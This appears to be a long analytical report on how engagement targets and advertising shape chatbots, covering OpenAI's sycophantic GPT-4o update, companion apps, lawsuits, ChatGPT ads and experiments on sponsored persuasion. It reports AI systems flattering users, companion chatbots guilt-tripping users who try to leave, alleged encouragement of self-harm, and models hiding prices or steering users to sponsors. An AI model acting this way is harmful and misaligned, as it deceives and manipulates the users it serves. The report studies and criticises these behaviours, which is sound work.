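The April update is strong evidence that users' approval is a poor measure of what is good for them. Many people also took it as evidence of greed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, told The New York Times that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). A count of monthly users does include people who log in because a chatbot has fed their delusions. But his remark does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted such users or knew that the update would produce them.

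Some evidence suggests a commercial motive. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Despite objections from its own testers, the company released a version of GPT-4o that did well on that measure. It also needed rapid growth to justify its valuation.

But the same facts fit a company that was trying to please its users and misread them. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". Return visits also predict revenue, so a manager who cared only about users could have made the same decision from the HH results as one who cared only about revenue. A charity with no investors would have run the same risk if it had trained its chatbot on thumbs-up clicks.

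OpenAI quickly withdrew the update even though its test users had preferred it, which counts in the company's favour. But by then the loudest users hated it and the company was being mocked in public, so a business that cared only about money would probably have withdrawn it too.

Money may have had more influence on what OpenAI chose to measure. In early 2023 OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT, a decision that was controversial internally. Two years later it still had no sycophancy test in its release process, though a researcher had described the danger in 2021 and a competitor had a working test in 2022. A company that depends on growth tends to measure growth first, and its managers then rely on the measures they have. The link to money is an inference, and the missing test may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI was growing extremely fast and was behind on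 many kinds of testing, and it says that research on related problems was already under way.

Internal records of why managers overruled the testers would be better evidence than anything published so far. They might include a forecast of how many subscribers HH would bring in, or show only that managers thought the testers were being fussy. OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, and such lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal records.

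### Users who wanted the warmth

OpenAI can reply that many users wanted a warmer chatbot. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users hated GPT-5, saying that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

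The protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, but the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite a second round of protests. In October 2025 Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be more like a friend again, and customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the change, since the head of ChatGPT had told staff that month that the safer model was not connecting with users.

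A lonely or ill person may get real comfort from a kind reply, and a company that stops giving such replies because experts prefer a cooler tone overrides an adult's judgment about their own life. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its first post-mortem, when it wrote that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people.

To test whether a chatbot can be warm without flattering, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, one like a close friend and one neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologize; only the content mattered. A chatbot could therefore tell someone kindly that they owe their sister an apology without the kindness doing any harm.

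Training such a chatbot is harder than writing a few such replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Their own experiment suggests a reason. They asked an AI model to write grading instructions for attractive qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" users' views. They then trained one small model on these instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite quality, and the supportive model agreed inappropriately about 6 points more often. They had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and the average gap across all 20 qualities was only 3 points. Still, a company trying to make its chatbot friendlier can easily make it more agreeable too, and a customer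 who picks the friendly personality may not have asked for that.

The argument from choice also holds only if people know what they are choosing. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the flattering chatbot as objective and fair as often as the critical one. Someone who thinks they are getting an honest opinion has not chosen flattery over honesty, even if they click thumbs-up and come back the next day. Users' reactions to HH fit this explanation. People in the A/B test saw its praise only in their own conversations, and they liked it. After the release, users could see that it was telling almost everyone they were brilliant, and many stopped taking the praise seriously.

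## How engagement targets shape chatbots and companion products

OpenAI chose the flattering GPT-4o update partly on the basis of return visits, and it kept setting usage targets after withdrawing the update. Such targets can change a chatbot's character even if nobody lists the change as a goal. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Some of these chatbots plead with users who try to leave.

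### From a target to a personality

A company with an engagement target chooses a metric, such as the share of users who come back each day, then A/B tests versions of the chatbot that differ in tone, memory or how often a reply ends with a question. It releases the version that scores best, and that version's behavior becomes the default that later versions have to beat. The company can do this without knowing why the version scored best. Users may accept a chatbot's constant offers of further help because the offers are useful or because refusing feels rude, and the measured gain is the same either way.

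A team that wants 5 percent more daily users can get there by releasing five versions that each add 1 percent. A tester who compares each version only with the one before may never see a change big enough to object to.

The winning habits then influence the training data. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, described how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. According to passages quoted in ziyunli's blog post of the same title, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept relying on this feedback, despite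 some colleagues' warnings that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

Only users who have stayed make these choices. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like effusive replies, and a tenth of the other half leave because of them. The share who like effusive replies then rises from 50 to about 53 percent, so these replies do slightly better in the next round of data even though no user's preferences have changed.

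### Why longer use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who use online platforms. In the model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a reflective side, whose judgment counts as the user's real interest. The paper's example is a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips while wishing the host would take it away. A host who judges only by what guests eat will refill the bowl.

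In the model, v is the average value of an item to the reflective side and W is what the user could have got from doing something else instead. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. Once the user has had enough, each item still has a probability p of triggering the impulse to take another, which brings no value and costs W. On average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

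benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side stays away. The table uses the illustrative values v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the product | p | q | Average session (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| More compulsive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
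| Too compulsive | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| More useful | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from two items to three. One halves the user's benefit and the other raises it by half, but a company that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the product more compulsive, its engagement numbers improve until users suddenly leave.

Some traits are good for users in moderation. If items also become more valuable as they become more compulsive, so that v = 2 + 2p, the user's benefit rises from 2 to 3 when p reaches 1/2 and falls back to 2 when p reaches 3/4, while the average session grows from two items to three and then five. A chatbot's warmth may work like this. If so, a company that raised it a little would benefit its users and increase engagement, but would have no obvious sign of when to stop.

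Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the problem can arise without greed. Greed could still make the problem worse by discouraging a company from finding out which kind of growth it has.

The model also gives some support to measuring return visits instead of time spent. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a user who returns probably expects some benefit. But the visit shows only that the expected benefit is above zero, and someone who gains 1 returns just as someone who gains 3 does. The model also assumes that users can estimate their benefit accurately, but people who mistake flattery for honest advice cannot. It leaves out how past use can change what a person wants later, which matters a great deal for a chatbot someone has come to love.

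### OpenAI's usage targets

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and said that spending less time in the product was often a sign that the product had worked. It said it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

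Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo of goals, which included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

The memo does not contradict the August statement, which mentioned return visits. But the 5 percent target had a deadline, while OpenAI said only that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

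Altman followed with a "code red" on 1 December, after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on benchmarks. Newsday reports that he delayed other products to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalized. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that Altman also asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The site's public judges favoured agreeable answers to mistaken moral claims, so a company that trains for that ranking has a reason to make its model more agreeable.

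Tangermann takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. That is possible, but speed and reliability help everyone, and the reported passages include no instruction to accept flattery. Altman also delayed work on advertising, putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of a new source of income. Judging by Fortune (2026), users' fondness for GPT-4o did influence its successors. OpenAI said it had considered feedback about that model's "conversational style and warmth" when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

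OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling with subscriber cancellations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The plan might have attracted more users, but it did not go ahead. OpenAI had barred developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after its experience with Replika, a companion app that used those models. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told The New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

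OpenAI had planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against the plan and that the company later fired her. OpenAI attributes the firing to a sex discrimination allegation, which she denies. In March OpenAI put the mode on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that staff feared unhealthy attachments and the exposure of minors, while investors saw large risks for a small gain. In September the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Investors usually add to the pressure to increase usage,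 but here their concerns helped stop a product designed for intimacy.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the company a chance to keep them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to these goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. Typical manipulative replies made the user feel guilty for leaving early, hinted at a secret still to come or described the companion grabbing the user by the arm.

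| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Five of the six apps sold premium extras. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation. Its clean record might come from its maker's legal form, the app's purpose or the lack of extras to sell, and one app is not enough to separate these explanations. Advertising does not neatly explain the pattern either, because Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate among the other five.

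De Freitas and colleagues regard the clingy goodbyes as part of how the apps normally behave, since these replies appeared after only four exchanges. The researchers had no internal documents, however, and a model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce such replies without any instruction. A company that compares versions of its app by how much time users spend on it would still have a reason to keep them.

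In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion either wished them a calm day or used one of five manipulative replies taken from companion apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting. After the neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. After the most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages on average.

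In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply were much more curious than the others but expected about the same enjoyment, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. In the first experiment, anger also made people write more, often to protest. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative goodbye, the person said again that they wanted to leave. This resembles what Kleinberg and colleagues describe, in which a person's impulsive side prolongs a session that their reflective side has already tried to end.

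Users may punish a company for such behaviour, but not reliably. When 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and imagined using the app, their intention to quit averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 74 after a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. After the "one more thing" reply, the tactic that held people longest, it was 43, about the same as after the neutral one. The participants were paid and didn't know the chatbot, though, and people who use a companion every night might tire of the tactic or become more vulnerable to it.

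### Companions and children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed such passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported, from unnamed sources, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. His reported complaint is the main evidence that Meta loosened its rules to make the chatbots more engaging, but it does not show that he knew of the passage about children.

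xAI made flirtation a feature. In July 2025 it added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok chatbot, with a relationship score that users could raise to unlock more intimate behaviour. The Washington Post reported in early 2026 that Musk had promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. This is close to session length, the measure that Kleinberg and colleagues show can rise while users lose out. Grok's looser rules have also cost xAI. Thubron describes how users flooded Musk's social network X with images that Grok had altered to undress people, some of them minors, after which some regions banned the chatbot and xAI had to make changes.

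Character.AI, which lets users talk to millions of invented characters, has faced the most serious claims. In 2024 a Florida mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Kentucky's attorney general later brought a case whose details became public in October 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes alleged conversations from 2025 in which a chatbot called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. No court has established these claims. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in the current version, but one journalist's test is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves in long conversations with a distressed teenager.

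In late 2025, about a year after the Florida suit, the company limited teenagers' time on the platform, tightened its age checks and then closed open-ended chats to users under 18.

General assistants now face similar claims. The parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google in November 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini and had asked it how to stop her "addiction" to talking with AI. Her lawyers allege that Google rushed out a model it knew was dangerous to gain on competitors. Google replied that it had long shown crisis hotlines in its search results and built the same protection into its AI features. The suit relies partly on a California law on companion chatbots that took effect this year.

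On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims echo the ones Meta settled in August. OpenAI also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, points out that it is not allowed to suggest it has feelings for the user. This restriction shows that such talk is a design choice. Elgan also sees it as an admission that OpenAI knowingly gives adults a harmful product, but that inference goes too far, because a company can reasonably allow adults things it denies to children. Common Sense Media tested the teenage version and called it an unacceptable risk that failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable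 risk*.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Companion chatbots can make people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study of daily conversations, participants felt less lonely after every session. They were also less lonely than a comparison group on four of the seven days, and the chatbot helped them more than they had predicted. Julian De Freitas, who also worked on the study of goodbyes, sees no contradiction between the two.

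*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At the end, people who had used it longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable each person had been at the start.

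That does not prove that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation, but each person decided how long to talk. Someone might talk to ChatGPT more because they were having a bad month. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the questions the team registered in advance concerned voice and conversation type, not the amount of use. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

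In the trial, people used the chatbot longest when it had an emotionally expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But when Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent the same amount of time, those using the voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This advantage shrank with heavier use. A design that increases use is therefore not necessarily harmful.

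The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the trial's minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million people who then used it each week. A trial that assigned some people to use a chatbot for an hour a day and others not to use one would provide much more evidence, though researchers might struggle to justify it for vulnerable people.

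### What each kind of revenue pays for

A company's way of charging determines whether it profits from a user who cannot stop talking.

| Source of revenue | What earns more | Effect of heavy use on profit | Likely temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Another month's renewal | Lowers it, unless it prevents cancellation | Make the chatbot hard to give up, but cheap to run |
| Payment by use | More text or computing | Raises it | Longer answers and unnecessary steps |
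| Advertising | More visits and attention | Raises it if the advertisements cover the computing | Keep the conversation going |
| Purchases inside the app | More paid extras | Depends on whether heavy users buy more | Charge for intimacy, as Replika did |

The company pays for the computing behind every message, so it can lose money on a heavy user who pays a flat fee. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) reports that the company has long underestimated both how many people would use ChatGPT and how expensive that would be.

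Under a flat fee, heavier use raises profit only if it persuades people to keep their subscription, and even then the added cost can outweigh the gain. As an illustration, suppose a customer pays $20 a month, each message costs the company 2 cents, and the chance of renewal each month is 90 percent, so the average subscription lasts ten months. With 300 messages a month, the company earns $14 a month after message costs, or $140 in total. If a more engaging version raises use to 450 messages and the renewal rate to 92 percent, the average subscription lasts 12.5 months, but the monthly margin falls to $11 and the total to $137.50.

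For the company, the ideal subscriber on this plan pays but rarely uses the service. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) describes a woman who fell in love with a ChatGPT persona and later lost interest. By the end of March 2025 she was barely using the service but still paying $200 a month for it.

A flat subscription fee gives OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations than its critics often suppose, but it still gives the company a reason to encourage attachment, because people hesitate to cancel something they would miss. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and they matter to OpenAI as potential subscribers, as evidence of growth for investors and as a source of training data. Advertising, which the next section covers, lets the company earn money directly from their attention.

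Fang and colleagues cite figures that put Character.AI's traffic at a fifth of Google Search's, and say that people spend about four times as long with companions as with assistants such as ChatGPT. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and what Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, calls significant revenue struggles. The legal trouble alone may have been enough to bankrupt it, but heavy use had not brought in the income it needed to survive.

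Character.AI's assets now include its users' conversations. In a court notice described in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, 40 attorneys general said the company had used people's chats, including what they disclosed about their health and emotions, to make money and train its product. The coalition has since grown to 42 and is trying to stop the company from selling the records of more than 21 million users, over two million of them minors, according to UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*. The only known bidder registered in Delaware the day before the company chose its main buyer. Under the proposed terms, the bidder could refuse requests to delete the chats and could resell them to anyone.

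## Advertising, sales and what models are told about their maker's interests

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Individual conversations could then earn money from advertisers, so the company had to decide what those advertisers could buy.

### How the programme grew

OpenAI set out its advertising rules first, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published that January. The central rule is "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, always offer a way to avoid ads, and not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

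Ads in ChatGPT first appeared below the answer, labeled and visually separated from it. Logged-in adults see them on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive plans have none. OpenAI said it would not show ads to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The system chooses ads based on the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. The ads are not supposed to influence the answers.

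The test soon became a large business. By the end of August, ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI was on course to book $2.5 billion of advertising in 2026, about 7 percent of its forecast revenue for the year.

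The way advertisers pay also changed. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* put the starting price at about $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared. By August, most campaigns either paid per click or used bidding that targets users likely to take an action the advertiser wants, such as buying something.

Charging advertisers per sale makes the promise about answers more expensive to keep. Suppose a mattress company pays OpenAI $40 for each sale, and two of every thousand people who see its ad buy a mattress. OpenAI earns $80 per thousand views. If the answer above the ad happened to describe that type of mattress more favorably and three people bought one, OpenAI would earn $120. The answer's wording would have raised revenue by half, even though nobody paid for the answer.

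Ads have also become more closely tied to the conversation. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads, with an example of one appearing while ChatGPT generates an image. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction and places the ad.

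The largest change is an ad that users can chat with. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described a trial format in which clicking an ad opens a chat, inside ChatGPT, with an agent representing the advertiser. ChatGPT drafts a profile of the business from its website, and the advertiser adds its own instructions. The agent can then answer questions, show products and collect the user's details. The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, a Reuters report, says OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September. The promise of independent answers covers what ChatGPT itself tells the user, but can hardly extend to an agent whose job is to sell.

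### Hitzig's resignation and Anthropic's refusal

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced models, resigned on the day ads started in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she doesn't object to advertising as such, since models are expensive to run. But users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating what she called "an archive of human candor" without precedent, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She argued that building advertising on that archive could make it possible to manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands.

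In her New York Times essay, she wrote that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles. She expected later ones to break them, because the business OpenAI was building gave it strong reasons to override its own rules. She proposed having corporate customers subsidize free users, an independent body oversee how OpenAI uses conversations, or a trust or cooperative hold the data for users.

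Nobody has publicly shown an ad changing a ChatGPT answer, so the worst of her forecast has not come true. Her point about the archive holds up better. Advertisers cannot read chats under the privacy principle, but OpenAI can still use them to decide which users see an ad and when. Users can turn this off, but people who confided in ChatGPT in 2024 had no reason to expect they would need to.

OpenAI defends ads as a way to fund access for people who cannot or will not subscribe. Running a fast free service costs a lot, and anyone who dislikes ads can upgrade or accept fewer messages. So far ads can cover only part of that cost. A billion dollars a year from ads is about one dollar for each of the billion people who used ChatGPT weekly in August, although some of them subscribe and others lived where ads had not started. OpenAI also said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer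 trust, but it gave no figures. Trust is also a weak test, because people keep trusting an adviser whose bias they cannot see.

Five weeks after the launch, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes*. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company trying to create more space for ads would have kept them. But OpenAI's attitude to advertising has changed with its finances. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called ads a "last resort" two years earlier.

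Anthropic took the opposite position five days before the ads appeared. In a statement quoted in VICE's *Anthropic Says Claude Stays Ad Free*, it ruled out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, advertisers' influence on Claude's replies, and product placements that users did not ask for. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into the causes, while one that earns from ads would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic argued that even ads clearly separate from the replies would push a company towards maximizing engagement.

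The statement came with a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign mocking ads in chatbots, so it was marketing as well as policy. Anthropic also gave up less revenue by forgoing ads than OpenAI would have, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use. The claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is overstated, since billing by use rewards longer answers and a company that sells subscriptions gains when free users reach their limits. Anthropic also left room to change the policy, saying it would explain why if it had to revisit it.

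### What the written rules permit

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both address the maker's interests. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec called "No other objectives", which bars a model from adopting goals of its own, including "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". OpenAI's notes for the latest revision it lists, dated 18 August 2026, mention no change to this section.

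In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. In it, Anthropic says it thinks its commercial success helps its mission but does not want Claude to "place intrinsic value on Anthropic's commercial success". It does want Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company. Beyond that, it says, Anthropic's interests should get no "special weight in how Claude informs, advises, or helps".

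| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's revenue | Not a goal the model may pursue for itself | Claude should not value it for its own sake |
| Harm to the maker | Protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm is among the document's aims | Claude should weigh harm that its own conduct causes |
| Talk about the maker and its rivals | General rules on objectivity apply | Claude should assess Anthropic as candidly as anything else |
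| Reliance | No encouraging of isolation or emotional reliance | No fostering of excessive engagement or reliance |

If a user asks which company's chatbot is better for legal research, both texts should lead the model to give an honest comparison. Anthropic is more explicit, saying that if Claude would normally help with a critical news story, it should help just as much when the story is about Anthropic. OpenAI relies on general rules against steering users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT.

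The exception for harm to the maker is the weak point in both texts. If Claude tells a customer that a competitor's model is cheaper and just as good, Anthropic loses money, but the constitution requires Claude to be candid about Anthropic's products, which settles the case in the customer's favour. That requirement gives less guidance on borderline requests that might embarrass the company, where a model could refuse in order to protect its maker's reputation and describe the refusal as prudence.

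Anthropic's rule on reliance covers more than OpenAI's. OpenAI's section "Respect real-world ties" is about companionship, and warns against language or behaviour that could deepen loneliness or emotional dependence. Anthropic also considers practical dependence, and accepts the kind that a person would "endorse on reflection". Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn to program, but it should teach a student who does. Both rules are hard to apply to a user who enjoys the chatbot's company and says so. Neither governs the product around the model, such as notifications or the price of an upgrade.

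The larger gap concerns other companies' revenue. "No other objectives" forbids goals that nobody with authority has given the model, but a business that builds a service on the model has authority to instruct it. A shop can tell its assistant to promote the shop's own goods. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages developers to follow the principles OpenAI sets for its own consumer products but does not require them to. Anthropic likewise lets business customers restrict and direct Claude, as long as they do not turn it against its users' interests. A model can therefore follow the rule about its maker's revenue and still favour a sponsor.

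### Experiments on selling and sponsorship

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when training rewards success with an audience. Two small open models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, wrote product pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience of language models chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts and, in a second method, also on the audience's reasons for its choices. An AI judge then checked the texts for misconduct.

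| Contest | Gain in success | Increase in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

Misconduct rose after training in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. This is similar to what happened with GPT-4o, since nobody rewarded dishonesty itself and the models learned it because it helped them win.

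The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. All the percentages are relative, and a rate can rise by 188.6 percent only if it starts below about 35 percent, so the behavior may have been rare to begin with. The audience could not check a claim, return a disappointing product or remember who had lied to it before. Real customers can, which should weaken the effect for products such as mattresses. Voters and people scrolling through posts do these things much less.

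Companies can also influence a finished model through instructions alone. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave current models situations in which the company's interest conflicted with the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 percent of the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. When users were in the middle of a purchase they had already decided on, GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options 94 percent of the time. Qwen 3 Next hid prices in 24 percent of comparisons that were unfavourable to the sponsor.

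Most of the models put the company ahead of the user in many of these situations. Their behaviour also depended on how much they reasoned before answering and how wealthy the user seemed. ChatGPT shows ads to users on its cheapest plans, so any difference by income would matter there. Wu and colleagues chose the instructions themselves, so their results show how models respond to a company that wants to favour sponsors, but not that OpenAI or xAI gives such instructions in its own products.

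*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling participants. With ordinary search, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20 percent expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade them to choose one, 61.2 percent did.

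Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce this, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, fewer than one in ten participants noticed it. Choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people without a firm preference are easy to sway, so someone choosing a mortgage would probably resist more. Still, the finding raises doubts about OpenAI's sponsored agents, whose main safeguard is likely to be a label.

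For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized product mentions into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the ads and preferred the answers that contained them. A company that compared user ratings for versions with and without ads could conclude that hidden advertising was an improvement.

There is less evidence that models favour their makers without being told to. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used 660 prompts in *DarkBench* to test models from five companies for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including brand bias. They concluded that some models are designed to favour their developers' products. Their tests can detect favouritism but can't show that it was designed, because a model may have learned to praise a product from its training text.

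### Three routes from money to an answer

Commercial interests can affect what a chatbot's user sees through a labelled ad beside the answer, paid influence inside the answer, or a gradual change in training that makes the model more profitable. Outsiders need different evidence to assess each of these.

| Route | Example | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | A hot sauce ad under a recipe | Records from test accounts |
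| Paid influence inside the answer | The recipe itself names the sponsor's sauce | Matched comparisons of answers, leaked or extracted instructions |
| Shift in training | Newer models suggest buying something more often | Comparisons across versions, and the company's own training and test records |

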